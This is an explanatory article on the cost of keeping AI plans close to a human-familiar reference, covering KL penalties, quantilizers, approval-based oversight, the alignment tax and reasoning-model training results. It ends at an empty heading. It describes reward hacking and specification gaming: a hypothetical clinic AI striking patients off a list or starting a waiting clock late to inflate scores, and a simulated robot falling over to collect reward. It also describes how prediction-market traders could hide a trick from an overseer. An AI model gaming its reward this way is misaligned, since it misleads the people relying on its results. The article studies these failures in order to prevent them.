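# What AI loses in capability when it is restricted to human-familiar plans

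## What does it mean to restrict an AI to human-familiar plans, and how is the cost measured?

Some proposals for making capable AI systems safer would restrict them to human-familiar plans, meaning plans that people would be fairly likely to produce or can recognise as sensible when shown them. This is a form of conservatism, the general name for any training or selection rule that keeps an AI's plans near a trusted reference. An AI restricted in this way will miss some plans that score higher. Estimates of this loss vary widely, partly because "familiar" has two meanings and "cost" has at least three.

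### Rewards, policies and references

Most of the debate concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI takes an action in some situation and receives a numerical score, called the reward. The AI's policy determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation, and training shifts the policy toward actions that bring more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so an AI can learn to make a move that brings no reward immediately but leads to one twenty steps later. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a reply or a long series of steps on a computer.

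In a board game the rules supply the reward, but no formula scores a good summary of a news article. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict what people prefer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit the reward model to those choices. The fit assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

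A newer method replaces the reward model with an automatic check where one exists, such as a known answer to a math problem or a set of tests for a program. Rewards based on these checks are called verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats them as one stage in training a modern language model, alongside imitation and human feedback.

The imitation-trained model from the start of the recipe also serves as the reference policy, which developers keep the new policy close to. It learned from text and examples mostly written by people, so closeness to it is a proxy for closeness to people. The proxy is imperfect because the model can assign some probability to things that no person would do.

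### How to measure the distance

Keeping one policy near another requires a measure of distance, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

Here π(a) is the probability that the trained policy takes action a, π₀(a) is the reference policy's probability for the same action, and the sum runs over all actions. The divergence is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and has no upper limit.

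Suppose the reference policy chooses a common plan 90% of the time and an odd plan 10% of the time. A trained policy that splits evenly between them has a divergence of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. A policy that always chooses the odd plan has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. For that policy, each tenfold drop in the odd plan's reference probability adds another 2.3 nats, so the divergence would be 13.8 nats if the reference policy chose the odd plan only once in a million times.

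KL divergence rises only a little when a policy drops one of the reference's habits, but a great deal when it adopts something the reference almost never does. A policy that always takes the common plan therefore diverges from the reference by only 0.11 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give this asymmetry as the reason KL divergence suits safety work: if the divergence is kept small, a very bad outcome that is unlikely under the reference stays unlikely under the policy. This assurance weakens when the reference is only an imitation of the people one trusts.

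### Three forms of the restriction

A KL penalty subtracts β · KL from the reward, where β is a number the developer picks. In the 90/10 example, the policy that always chooses the odd plan loses 0.23 points of reward at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it loses 2.3, which may be more than the plan is worth. A KL budget instead caps the total divergence.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizing in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top slice, such as the best 10%. With a 10% cutoff, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the reference distribution.

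In approval-based training, an overseer scores each step by how good it looks in advance, and later outcomes do not affect the score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed one version, MONA, at Google DeepMind.

### Two senses of "familiar"

A KL limit restricts plans according to how likely people, or a model of them, are to produce them, while approval depends on whether people can recognize a good plan when they see it. The two criteria often give the same result.

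When a plan is hard to think of but easy to check, a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy can rule it out even though an overseer would approve it. Suppose a delivery firm's AI proposes a route that begins by driving away from most of the customers. No dispatcher would draw it, but an overseer with a map can add up the distances in a minute, see that the route is 15% shorter than the usual one, and approve it. If the reference policy gives that route one chance in a million, an AI that always chooses it has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, which exceeds a tight budget.

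A plan can also be familiar, in the sense that people are likely to choose it, and still be one they would reject on reflection. A tired dispatcher, for example, may often send vans out in the order the parcels arrived, but would reject that plan after looking at the map. Because a KL limit keeps the AI close to human behaviour, it preserves common mistakes like this one along with common human caution.

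Farquhar and colleagues hold that people find it easier to evaluate plans than to generate and execute them. An overseer could approve only steps that fit a plan the overseer could carry out alone, but they think this is probably too conservative. They prefer an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be. Some plans would still fail both tests, because people could neither carry them out alone nor predict their usefulness. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and understood its brilliance only after the game.

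Unlike a plan's probability under a fixed reference policy, its recognisability depends on who is looking, how long they have and what help they get. A plan that baffles a busy manager may make sense to a research team with a month to study it.

### Why anyone would want this

The case for conservatism rests on the claim that measured reward is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. A learned reward model, for example, is trained only on human judgements of answers that the reference policy produced. As training moves the language model away from that policy, its answers become less like the ones people judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. The score keeps rising while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls.

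More data of the same kind may not fix this. Ackermann and colleagues show that the standard procedure may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. A reward model cannot match human judgement everywhere, so training fits it as closely as possible to the answers in its data. The reward model that fits those answers best is generally not the one that best fits the answers a later policy gives.

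Hand-written rewards have a similar weakness. MIRI's announcement describes an AI tasked with curing cancer, which could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. The designers did not rule this out in the goal because it did not occur to them. A reference distribution based on human conduct gives such a plan very little weight, so the omission matters less. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a strategy people cannot follow may be a good one that nobody had discovered or a bad one that the reward scored wrongly, and overseers cannot reliably tell which, but restricting the AI excludes both. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach gives up optimal policies in exchange for some protection against catastrophic ones.

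Whether that exchange is a good one depends on what the reward leaves out. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, works through the cases by splitting true value into an explicit reward and an implicit part that nobody wrote down:

true value = explicit reward + implicit part

If the implicit part can only be a loss, possibly an enormous one, and the reference distribution rarely incurs it, quantilizing gives the best available guarantee. Taking the highest-scoring action gives none, because that action might carry the entire hidden loss. If losses are bounded but gains are not, full optimisation may give a better guarantee than imitation. If the implicit part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the reference distribution gives any guarantee. According to the post, this last case is the appropriate model for fully general, autonomous tasks.

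The post adds that even where quantilizing gives the best guarantee, it improves on plain imitation only if the reference distribution contains actions that are both reasonably common and much better than average. If good plans are too rare in that distribution, the restriction excludes most of their benefit along with the danger.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Lost measured reward is the drop in the training score, or in a benchmark score, when a developer adds the restriction. It is easy to measure, and almost any binding restriction produces some. Lost true value is the drop in what the developer actually wanted. Measuring it requires a separate standard, such as careful human judges or tests that the AI never trained on. Researchers who cannot collect many human judgements sometimes use a large reward model in place of the human and train a smaller one to imitate it, so that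 they can track how the two scores diverge. Lost ground to a rival is the business, influence or time that a developer gives up to a competitor without the restriction.

An invented example shows how they differ. An AI manages a clinic's waiting list, and its measured reward is the percentage fall in recorded waiting time. True value, on the same scale, is the score the clinic's managers would give if they understood everything the AI had done. For the plan in each row, the last two columns show what the clinic loses by opening evening sessions instead.

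| Plan | Would people think of it? | Would they accept it on inspection? | Measured reward | True value | Measured reward lost | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open evening sessions | Yes | Yes | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Book patients in a strange order that leaves no gaps | No | Yes | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Open evening sessions and start the waiting clock a month late | Seldom | No | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
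| Strike off anyone who misses one early-morning call | Seldom | No | 90 | −50 | 50 | −90 |

An unrestricted AI strikes patients off the waiting list, since that plan has the highest measured reward. This is reward hacking, which means getting high measured reward through behaviour that the developer would reject if they understood it. A tight KL limit leaves the AI with evening sessions, which lower the clinic's measured reward by 50 points but actually leave it 90 points better off. Giving up the late-clock plan loses nothing real, because the 40 points of measured reward that the clinic forgoes never corresponded to any shorter wait.

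The restriction can lose real benefit by ruling out the strange booking order, and how much it loses depends on the sense of "familiar". Approval-based training can keep that plan because the managers can check the calendar, but a tight KL limit rules it out, and the clinic loses 20 points of real benefit. If someone repaired the reward so that the two tricks no longer scored above their true worth, the unrestricted AI would choose the strange booking order, and the KL limit would simply leave the clinic 20 points worse off. The same restriction can therefore help when the reward is bad and do harm once it is repaired, so a figure for lost measured reward is hard to interpret without knowing how far to trust the reward.

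Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern in a real experiment, in which they trained a model to write tests and then code to pass them. The restricted version earned less measured reward than the ordinary one but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

How much ground a developer loses to a rival depends on what customers can see. If a rival's AI strikes patients off the waiting lists and the rival advertises a 90% fall in waiting times, a hospital group that looks only at the recorded figures will buy it, even though the cautious developer's product is better. If the hospital group audits the lists, the cautious developer need only worry about a rival whose AI uses the strange booking order. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, describes how the company launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safety measures that blocked some legitimate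 uses, and rivals with fewer such measures saw wider adoption. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

### Paying the alignment tax, or reducing it

"Alignment tax" is the usual term for a safer system's overall extra cost or lost performance compared with the less safe alternative. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the term in a 2019 talk that he shared in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and Wiktionary's *alignment tax* records that he credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax the safe version is useless and the choice is between an unsafe AI and none.

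The alignment tax is broader than the cost of conservatism. Leike divides it into lost performance, development expense and delay before release, and only lost performance overlaps with what an AI loses by forgoing plans. He suggests measuring it in computation. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unrestricted model, it needs twice the computing power at the time of use, a tax of 100%. This method gives a usable number, but it has the same ambiguity as the clinic's waiting times, since the models are matched only on some measured score. The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, to similarly sized models without that training.

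Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. The first is to pay it, which means that developers accept the weaker system. They may do so because someone persuades them to or, according to the EA Forum entry on the subject, because they coordinate so that a whole group does the same. In the clinic's case, a rule could require every supplier's AI to stick to plans the managers understand. The second is to reduce the tax, by favouring methods that are easier to align or by making existing methods easier to align.

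For human-familiar plans, reducing the tax means making more of the good plans safe to use. Ackermann and colleagues do this by periodically retraining the reward model on the old human comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. The corrected reward model stays accurate further from the reference policy, and in their summarisation and chatbot experiments the final policy improved without any new human labels. In approval-based training, the corresponding step is to equip the overseer better, and Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and commissioned research teams as ways to do this. But market traders who notice that a plan will score well through a trick can profit by betting on its success and have no reason to reveal the trick, so the overseer may approve the plan.

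## How much can an AI gain while staying close to its reference?

A KL penalty trades off reward against closeness to the reference policy. This trade-off has an exact solution, so if we know how reward varies across the reference policy's plans, we can calculate how much reward the AI loses under a given restriction.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A developer using a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

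J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of the plans that π chooses, π₀ is the reference policy, and β is the penalty per nat. The solution is

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each plan's reference probability by exp(reward/β). It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all plans, so that the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for r(a) and substituting the result into J gives

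J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy scores as high.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory papers by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat it as updating a belief on evidence. The reference policy is the prior belief about what to do, and exp(reward/β) is the evidence. The policy will therefore adopt an improbable plan only if the evidence for it is strong.

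How closely the best policy stays to the reference depends on β. In the earlier example, the reference policy picks the common plan 90% of the time and the odd plan 10%. If the odd plan scores one point higher than the common one, the best policy picks it 11% of the time at β = 10, 23% at β = 1, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. If the odd plan's reference probability were 1 in 10,000, it would have to score 9.2 · β points higher than the common plan for the best policy to pick the two equally often.

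*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generators, shows that the policy collapses onto the single highest-scoring plan as the penalty weight β approaches zero. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward, so the penalty keeps the policy varied as well as cautious. Sometimes many plans tie for the top score, as they do when an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. In that case, Dymetman shows that lowering β toward zero leaves the reference policy with the failures removed and the successes in their original proportions.

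Real neural networks may not reach the distribution the formula predicts, because they cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman trained a very simple model to produce three-symbol sequences in which the first symbol matches the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences meet this condition, and the reference gave those nine a total probability of about 35%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the trained model put 97% of its probability on one of them. A weak penalty can therefore leave an AI with a narrower range of outputs than the formula predicts.

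The formula also gives the size of the gain. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the best policy's average reward exceeds the reference policy's by

β · [ KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*) ]

A developer can estimate this number before any training by scoring samples from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(reward/β). But the estimate only reflects plans that appear in the samples, and a thousand samples will probably miss an excellent plan that the reference produces once in a million attempts.

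### The price of an unusual plan

If a policy always carries out a plan that has probability p under the reference, its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p). For a 1-in-10,000 plan, the divergence is 9.2 nats.

The relevant probability is the total probability of all acceptable plans. An adviser could word a recommendation to refinance a loan in millions of ways, and each exact wording is extremely rare. But if the reference policy recommends refinancing in some form 1% of the time, a policy can always recommend it while diverging from the reference by only 4.6 nats, provided it keeps the wordings in their original proportions. Dymetman proves that no policy that guarantees success can diverge less.

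Succeeding only part of the time costs less. If the reference succeeds with probability p, the lowest price of succeeding with probability μ is

μ · ln(μ/p) + (1 − μ) · ln((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

If the reference succeeds once in 10,000 tries, this comes to 3.9 nats to succeed half the time and 8.0 nats to succeed 90% of the time. Dymetman uses the same relationship to show that β means little on its own. To reach 90% success, a developer needs β = 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

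Divergence from the reference adds up over the steps of a plan. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that a language model's divergence for a whole reply is the expected sum of the divergences at each token (a word or word fragment). *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves this using the fact that the probability of a sequence is a product, which the logarithm turns into a sum. The expected sum is an average over the situations that the trained policy reaches, which the reference may have rarely encountered.

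Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the reference would take each one half the time, given the steps before it. Always following the plan gives a KL divergence from the reference of 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats, about the same as a single one-in-a-million choice, even though no individual step would seem odd. A plan that opens with a 1-in-10,000 move and then continues exactly as the reference would from there has a divergence of 9.2 nats, whatever its length. A KL limit therefore tightly restricts long plans that need a particular choice at every step, but leaves a fair amount of room for one unusual decision with a routine follow-through.

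### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of the reference distribution, keeping the original proportions. Leaving aside ties at the boundary, each plan it keeps has probability π₀(a)/q, and every other plan has probability zero. Each kept plan is therefore 1/q times as likely as before, so the logarithm in the KL formula is ln(1/q) for all of them, which makes the divergence ln(1/q) too. With a 1% cutoff, the divergence is 4.6 nats.

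The bound on harm takes one more line. Let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which may be zero but not negative. Then

expected harm = Σ (π₀(a)/q) · c(a), over the plans kept
≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a), over all plans

The second sum is the reference policy's own expected harm. If the reference causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 does so at most once in 10,000. With q = 1/10,000, the bound weakens to once in 100.

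*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The guarantee has to hold for every possible pattern of harm, including one where a single plan carries all the harm, so no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. A quantilizer maximizes expected score within this limit by raising the highest-scoring plans to their maximum allowed probability until the total probability is used up.

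MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an AI quantilizes ten successive decisions at q = 1/10, the total divergence is 23 nats and some sequences of decisions become ten billion times as likely as under the reference. Expected harm is still at most ten times the reference's if the harms of separate decisions add up. That bound fails if the harm comes from a particular combination, such as a series of trades that are ruinous only together. MIRI also describes problems when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, because the bound is a multiple of the reference's expected harm, which is then already large.

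Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the true one. In one task, a simulated robot earned its stated reward by leaning forward, while its true reward depended on how far it moved and how long it kept going. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers instead imitated the best of 3,835 recorded attempts, ranked by the stated reward. Imitating only the top 1% (q = 0.01), or about 38 recordings, worked substantially better than plain imitation, but looser selections such as the top half or quarter made little difference. In the other two tasks, a driving problem and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning on true reward in all three tasks. In these tests, it was easier for quantilizers to avoid the worst results than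 to improve on the human demonstrations.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers often use best-of-n sampling, a simple method related to quantilizing, with language models. They draw n answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so it is at most n times as likely as under the reference policy.

The usual formula for the divergence is

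KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If answers are ranked by percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, taking the best of n makes an answer at percentile u about n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winning answers. The logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u, and ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 8.2 nats for n = 10,000.

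Researchers had used this formula as an exact equality since at least 2020. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. At most, the policy can always give the better answer, so its divergence from the reference never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat, as with long texts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to continuous outputs and showed that it becomes an equality when every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

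### A ceiling on the gain

Mroueh also proves a limit that applies to every training method. Call the reward sub-Gaussian if its extreme values under the reference policy are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (The precise condition is that the average of exp(λ · (r − mean)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ.) Then

average gain in reward ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

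The proof follows from the penalised objective. Since J(π) can never exceed β · ln Z, the gain over the reference is at most β · KL plus β times the logarithm of the average of exp((r − mean)/β). The sub-Gaussian condition with λ = 1/β limits that last term to σ²/(2β), so

gain ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every β. Choosing β = σ/√(2 · KL) minimises the right-hand side and gives the ceiling. If rewards are exactly normally distributed, the best KL-penalised policy reaches it.

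Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. Mroueh notes that no algorithm can exceed the bound, and that raising it requires a reference policy whose rewards have a fatter upper tail. For somewhat fatter tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

### An illustration: thin and heavy tails

This invented example assumes that the AI ranks plans by their true value. A developer runs a quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 and considers tightening it to q = 1/100, which would halve the divergence and cut the largest possible harm a hundredfold.

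Suppose first that plan values follow a normal distribution. The best fraction q of plans then averages φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cutoff in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve there. Moving from the best 1 in 10,000 plans to the best 1 in 100 lowers the expected gain from 3.96 to 2.67 standard deviations, so the developer keeps about two thirds of it.

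Suppose that values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, a standard model for quantities like large fortunes, where a few cases are far larger than the rest. The worst plan has value 1, and the share of plans worth more than v is v^(−1.5). The cutoff value is then q^(−2/3), and plans above it are worth three times as much on average. Tightening q reduces the expected value about 21-fold, from 1,392 to 65.

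| Cutoff q | KL (nats) | Largest multiple of the reference's harm | Normal: average gain (σ) | Ceiling σ√(2·KL) | Pareto: average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 10 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 14 |
| 1/100 | 4.6 | 100 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 65 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 3.37 | 3.72 | 300 |
| 1/10,000 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 3.96 | 4.29 | 1,392 |

The loss is larger still in an all-or-nothing task where only a 1-in-10,000 plan has any value. The quantilizer always chooses that plan at q = 1/10,000 but only 1% of the time at q = 1/100, so the expected value falls a hundredfold.

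How much an AI loses by staying close to its reference policy depends on how rare the best plans are under that policy and how much better they are than the plans just inside the limit. If good plans are common, or the rare ones are only slightly better, the AI loses little under a tight restriction. Whether real tasks are like this has to be tested empirically.

A benchmark that counts wins can hide the difference. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n samples beats a single reference sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 10,000 samples to 100 lowers that figure only from 99.99% to 99%, whether the values are normally or Pareto distributed, so the benchmark would show almost no loss in either case.

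### The form of the limit matters too

A quantilizer and a KL budget can allow the same divergence but very different behaviour. In the all-or-nothing task, a 1% quantilizer diverges from the reference by 4.6 nats and succeeds 1% of the time. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats can succeed about 57% of the time, because KL divergence averages over plans and does not cap how much more likely each one can become.

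With Pareto-distributed values, an AI can gain a lot while staying close to its reference. Plans worth more than a million have a combined probability of one in a billion under the reference. A policy that picks from them once in a thousand decisions, and otherwise follows the reference, has a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats, but those picks add about 3,000 to its average value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if values under the reference have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average within any limit on KL divergence. If the tail is light, such a limit does restrict the gain. The theorem also applies to a reward with heavy-tailed errors, in which case the high average may be worthless. It also requires the tail to continue far enough, and with a finite set of plans the average can't exceed the value of the best one.

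The shape of the tail also determines how much risk a quantilizer should take. If k is the reference policy's expected hidden harm, *when to use quantilization* gives the guaranteed value as the average score of the best fraction q of plans, minus k/q. Suppose k is 0.001, in the same units as the plans' values. With normal values, the guarantee is highest when q is about 1 in 300. At 1 in 10,000 it is negative, because the possible harm of 10 exceeds the expected gain of 3.96. With Pareto values, the best q is about 1 in 8 billion, and a developer who used it would accept up to 8 million units of harm in return for an expected 12 million units of value.

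## What has the KL penalty cost in training language models?

The formula in the previous section describes the best policy under a KL penalty, but a real training run has a limited number of steps and may never reach that policy. To measure the penalty's effect in practice, researchers train the same language model with different penalties and compare the results. Most of these comparisons involve reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and most use mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Strong penalties generally lowered scores, very small ones did little harm, and some training runs failed without a penalty.

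### Why developers dropped the penalty for reasoning models

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times. Training then makes answers that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely. The original version of GRPO includes a KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was trained with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001 (Huang, Wu and colleagues, *ARMOR*, 2026).

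*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because training on human feedback is meant to keep a model close to where it started, whereas a reasoning model can move a long way. The recipe scored 50% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Ordinary GRPO scored 30%. *DAPO* attributes the 20-point gain to five other changes, the largest of which, worth eight points, was to skip questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. No run isolates the removal of the penalty, so the gain is little evidence of how much the penalty had limited performance.

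DAPO still restrains the model through clipping, which limits how far a policy moves from its own recent version in each round of training. With the usual setting, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, so a token at 1% gets to about 1.2%. DAPO raised this limit to 28% because the lower one held back unlikely tokens. Clipping slows the policy's movement away from the reference model but does not limit how far it eventually gets, because a token rising 28% a round can go from 1% to 90% in 19 rounds.

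The South Korean company NAVER made the same choice for its reasoning model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the model's technical report, explains that in early experiments the penalty kept the model from exploring diverse behaviours. The penalty also added a lot of computation, because the reference model had to process the answers too. The report gives no scores for this comparison.

NAVER did use a penalty of 0.1, which it calls relatively strong, when it trained the same model on human preferences. The reward came from a learned reward model instead of an automatic check. This fits the argument that learned rewards become unreliable far from the reference policy, although NAVER's reason was training stability. When this stage followed the reasoning training, the model's reasoning got slightly worse. The penalty may have contributed, since it pulled the model toward a checkpoint from before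 the reasoning training, but the report does not isolate its effect. NAVER solved the problem by mixing both kinds of training in every batch.

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes dropping the KL penalty as common practice in reasoning training. Huang and colleagues report that developers who keep it typically make it very small.

### How much a given coefficient restricts a model

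The coefficients in these experiments range from 0.0001 to 1. In the table below, a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero. The middle column shows the penalty for always giving an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million. The last column applies the formula from the previous section to a question that the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time.

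| Coefficient β | Charge for a one-in-a-million answer (points) | Success rate of the best penalised policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0014 | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | over 99.99% |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 99.96% |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 76% |
| 1 | 13.8 | 23% |

In theory, a coefficient of 0.1 or less barely reduces accuracy on such a question. Real runs can lose more, for at least two reasons. The formula assumes that the policy only shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones, but a neural network that learns to solve more problems also changes the wording, layout and length of its answers, and the penalty applies to those changes too. The penalty may also slow learning, so that a run of a few hundred steps stops well short of the best policy. Coefficients from different experiments are only roughly comparable, because some algorithms rescale the reward.

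### Mathematics and code

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made one of the most direct comparisons of different penalty strengths. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with the penalty's coefficient, β, set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They then tested the models on other mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training had not covered. Raising β lowered scores on both kinds of test. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict what short programs would output, or which inputs they had received. It did better with no penalty than with any of several versions of the penalty at β = 0.1.

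The way a developer applies the penalty also affects the result. Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible reply, so training estimates it from the replies that the model happens to produce. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of π/π₀ for each reply. If a developer subtracts this from the reward, it pushes the policy toward the reference by the right amount on average. If the developer instead adds it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises, the push averages out to zero:

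Σ π · ∇ ln π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇ 1 = 0

One estimate of the KL divergence adds only noise to the network's training updates when it is put in the loss, and several of Shah and colleagues' runs with this setup became unstable. GRPO puts a different estimate in the loss. That version trained stably, but it penalises something other than the intended divergence.

Switching from GRPO's version of the KL penalty to the simple estimate in the reward, at β = 0.05, raised Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science in relative terms, and Llama's by 16% and 4%. Some of the performance loss that researchers measure with GRPO may therefore come from its form of the penalty and not from staying near the reference model.

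Lu and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,500 mathematics problems, using both GRPO with a KL coefficient of β = 0.001 and a version of DAPO with no KL penalty. Across all test questions, the DAPO version scored higher with each model: 49.6% against 48.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 57.6% against 56.5% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 60.7% against 54.1% with Qwen3-1.7B. These gains shouldn't all be credited to the missing penalty, because the DAPO version also had looser clipping and a coefficient of 0.001 should hardly restrict the model.

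Lu and colleagues also tried a much larger KL coefficient, β = 0.04, to deal with training collapse, in which a model's accuracy falls sharply after hundreds of steps of improvement. The stronger penalty delayed the collapse but lowered accuracy. They think it kept the model too close to its starting point to explore.

Their own remedy was to vary the instructions that came with each problem, without using a penalty. They used 13 prompt templates, or 35 for the DeepSeek model, including one with an instruction to check the work in a separate section. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then kept improving for more than 2,000 steps and reached 51.8%. The method delays collapse without ruling it out, but it shows that a developer can make training more stable without holding the model near a reference.

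### Stability without progress

Huang and colleagues tested what a penalty does late in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without one until its AIME 2024 score peaked at 37%, after 140 steps. They then continued training from that checkpoint with several different penalties, using the checkpoint as the reference model.

With no penalty, the model kept improving on the training problems while its AIME score fell. With the penalty weight β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the AIME score rose briefly, then fell. At β = 1 the score stayed steady, but the model stopped improving because the penalty kept the policy too close to the checkpoint to learn anything useful. Two different ways of estimating the divergence gave much the same results. Using the original base model as the reference instead of the checkpoint quickly made performance worse.

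The decline occurred because the model had learned habits that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. This was not ordinary reward hacking, because correct answers earned the reward in training and counted as success on the test.

Huang and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to the asymmetry of KL divergence. The penalty increases little when a policy drops one of the reference's behaviors. They also measured the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀‖π), known as forward KL, which rises steeply when a policy stops doing things the reference often does. Raising β cut the ordinary divergence drastically but reduced the forward KL much less. The model still used the reference's solution methods, but only a few of them, and it had lost others that worked on new problems.

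ARMOR, a proposed alternative to the KL penalty, adds one correct answer from the reference model to each group of answers that the policy learns from. It also trains a blend of the two models instead of the policy alone. The policy can then learn from the reference model's good answers without being penalized for going beyond them.

ARMOR continued from the same checkpoint and raised the AIME 2024 score from 37.1% to 43.0%. That result is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same test to choose which checkpoint to report. But the AIME 2025 score also rose, from 15.2% to 18.1%, as did the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 38.3% to 42.5%. Generating the extra answers made sampling take about 25% more computation.

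### Better reasoning, weaker general skills

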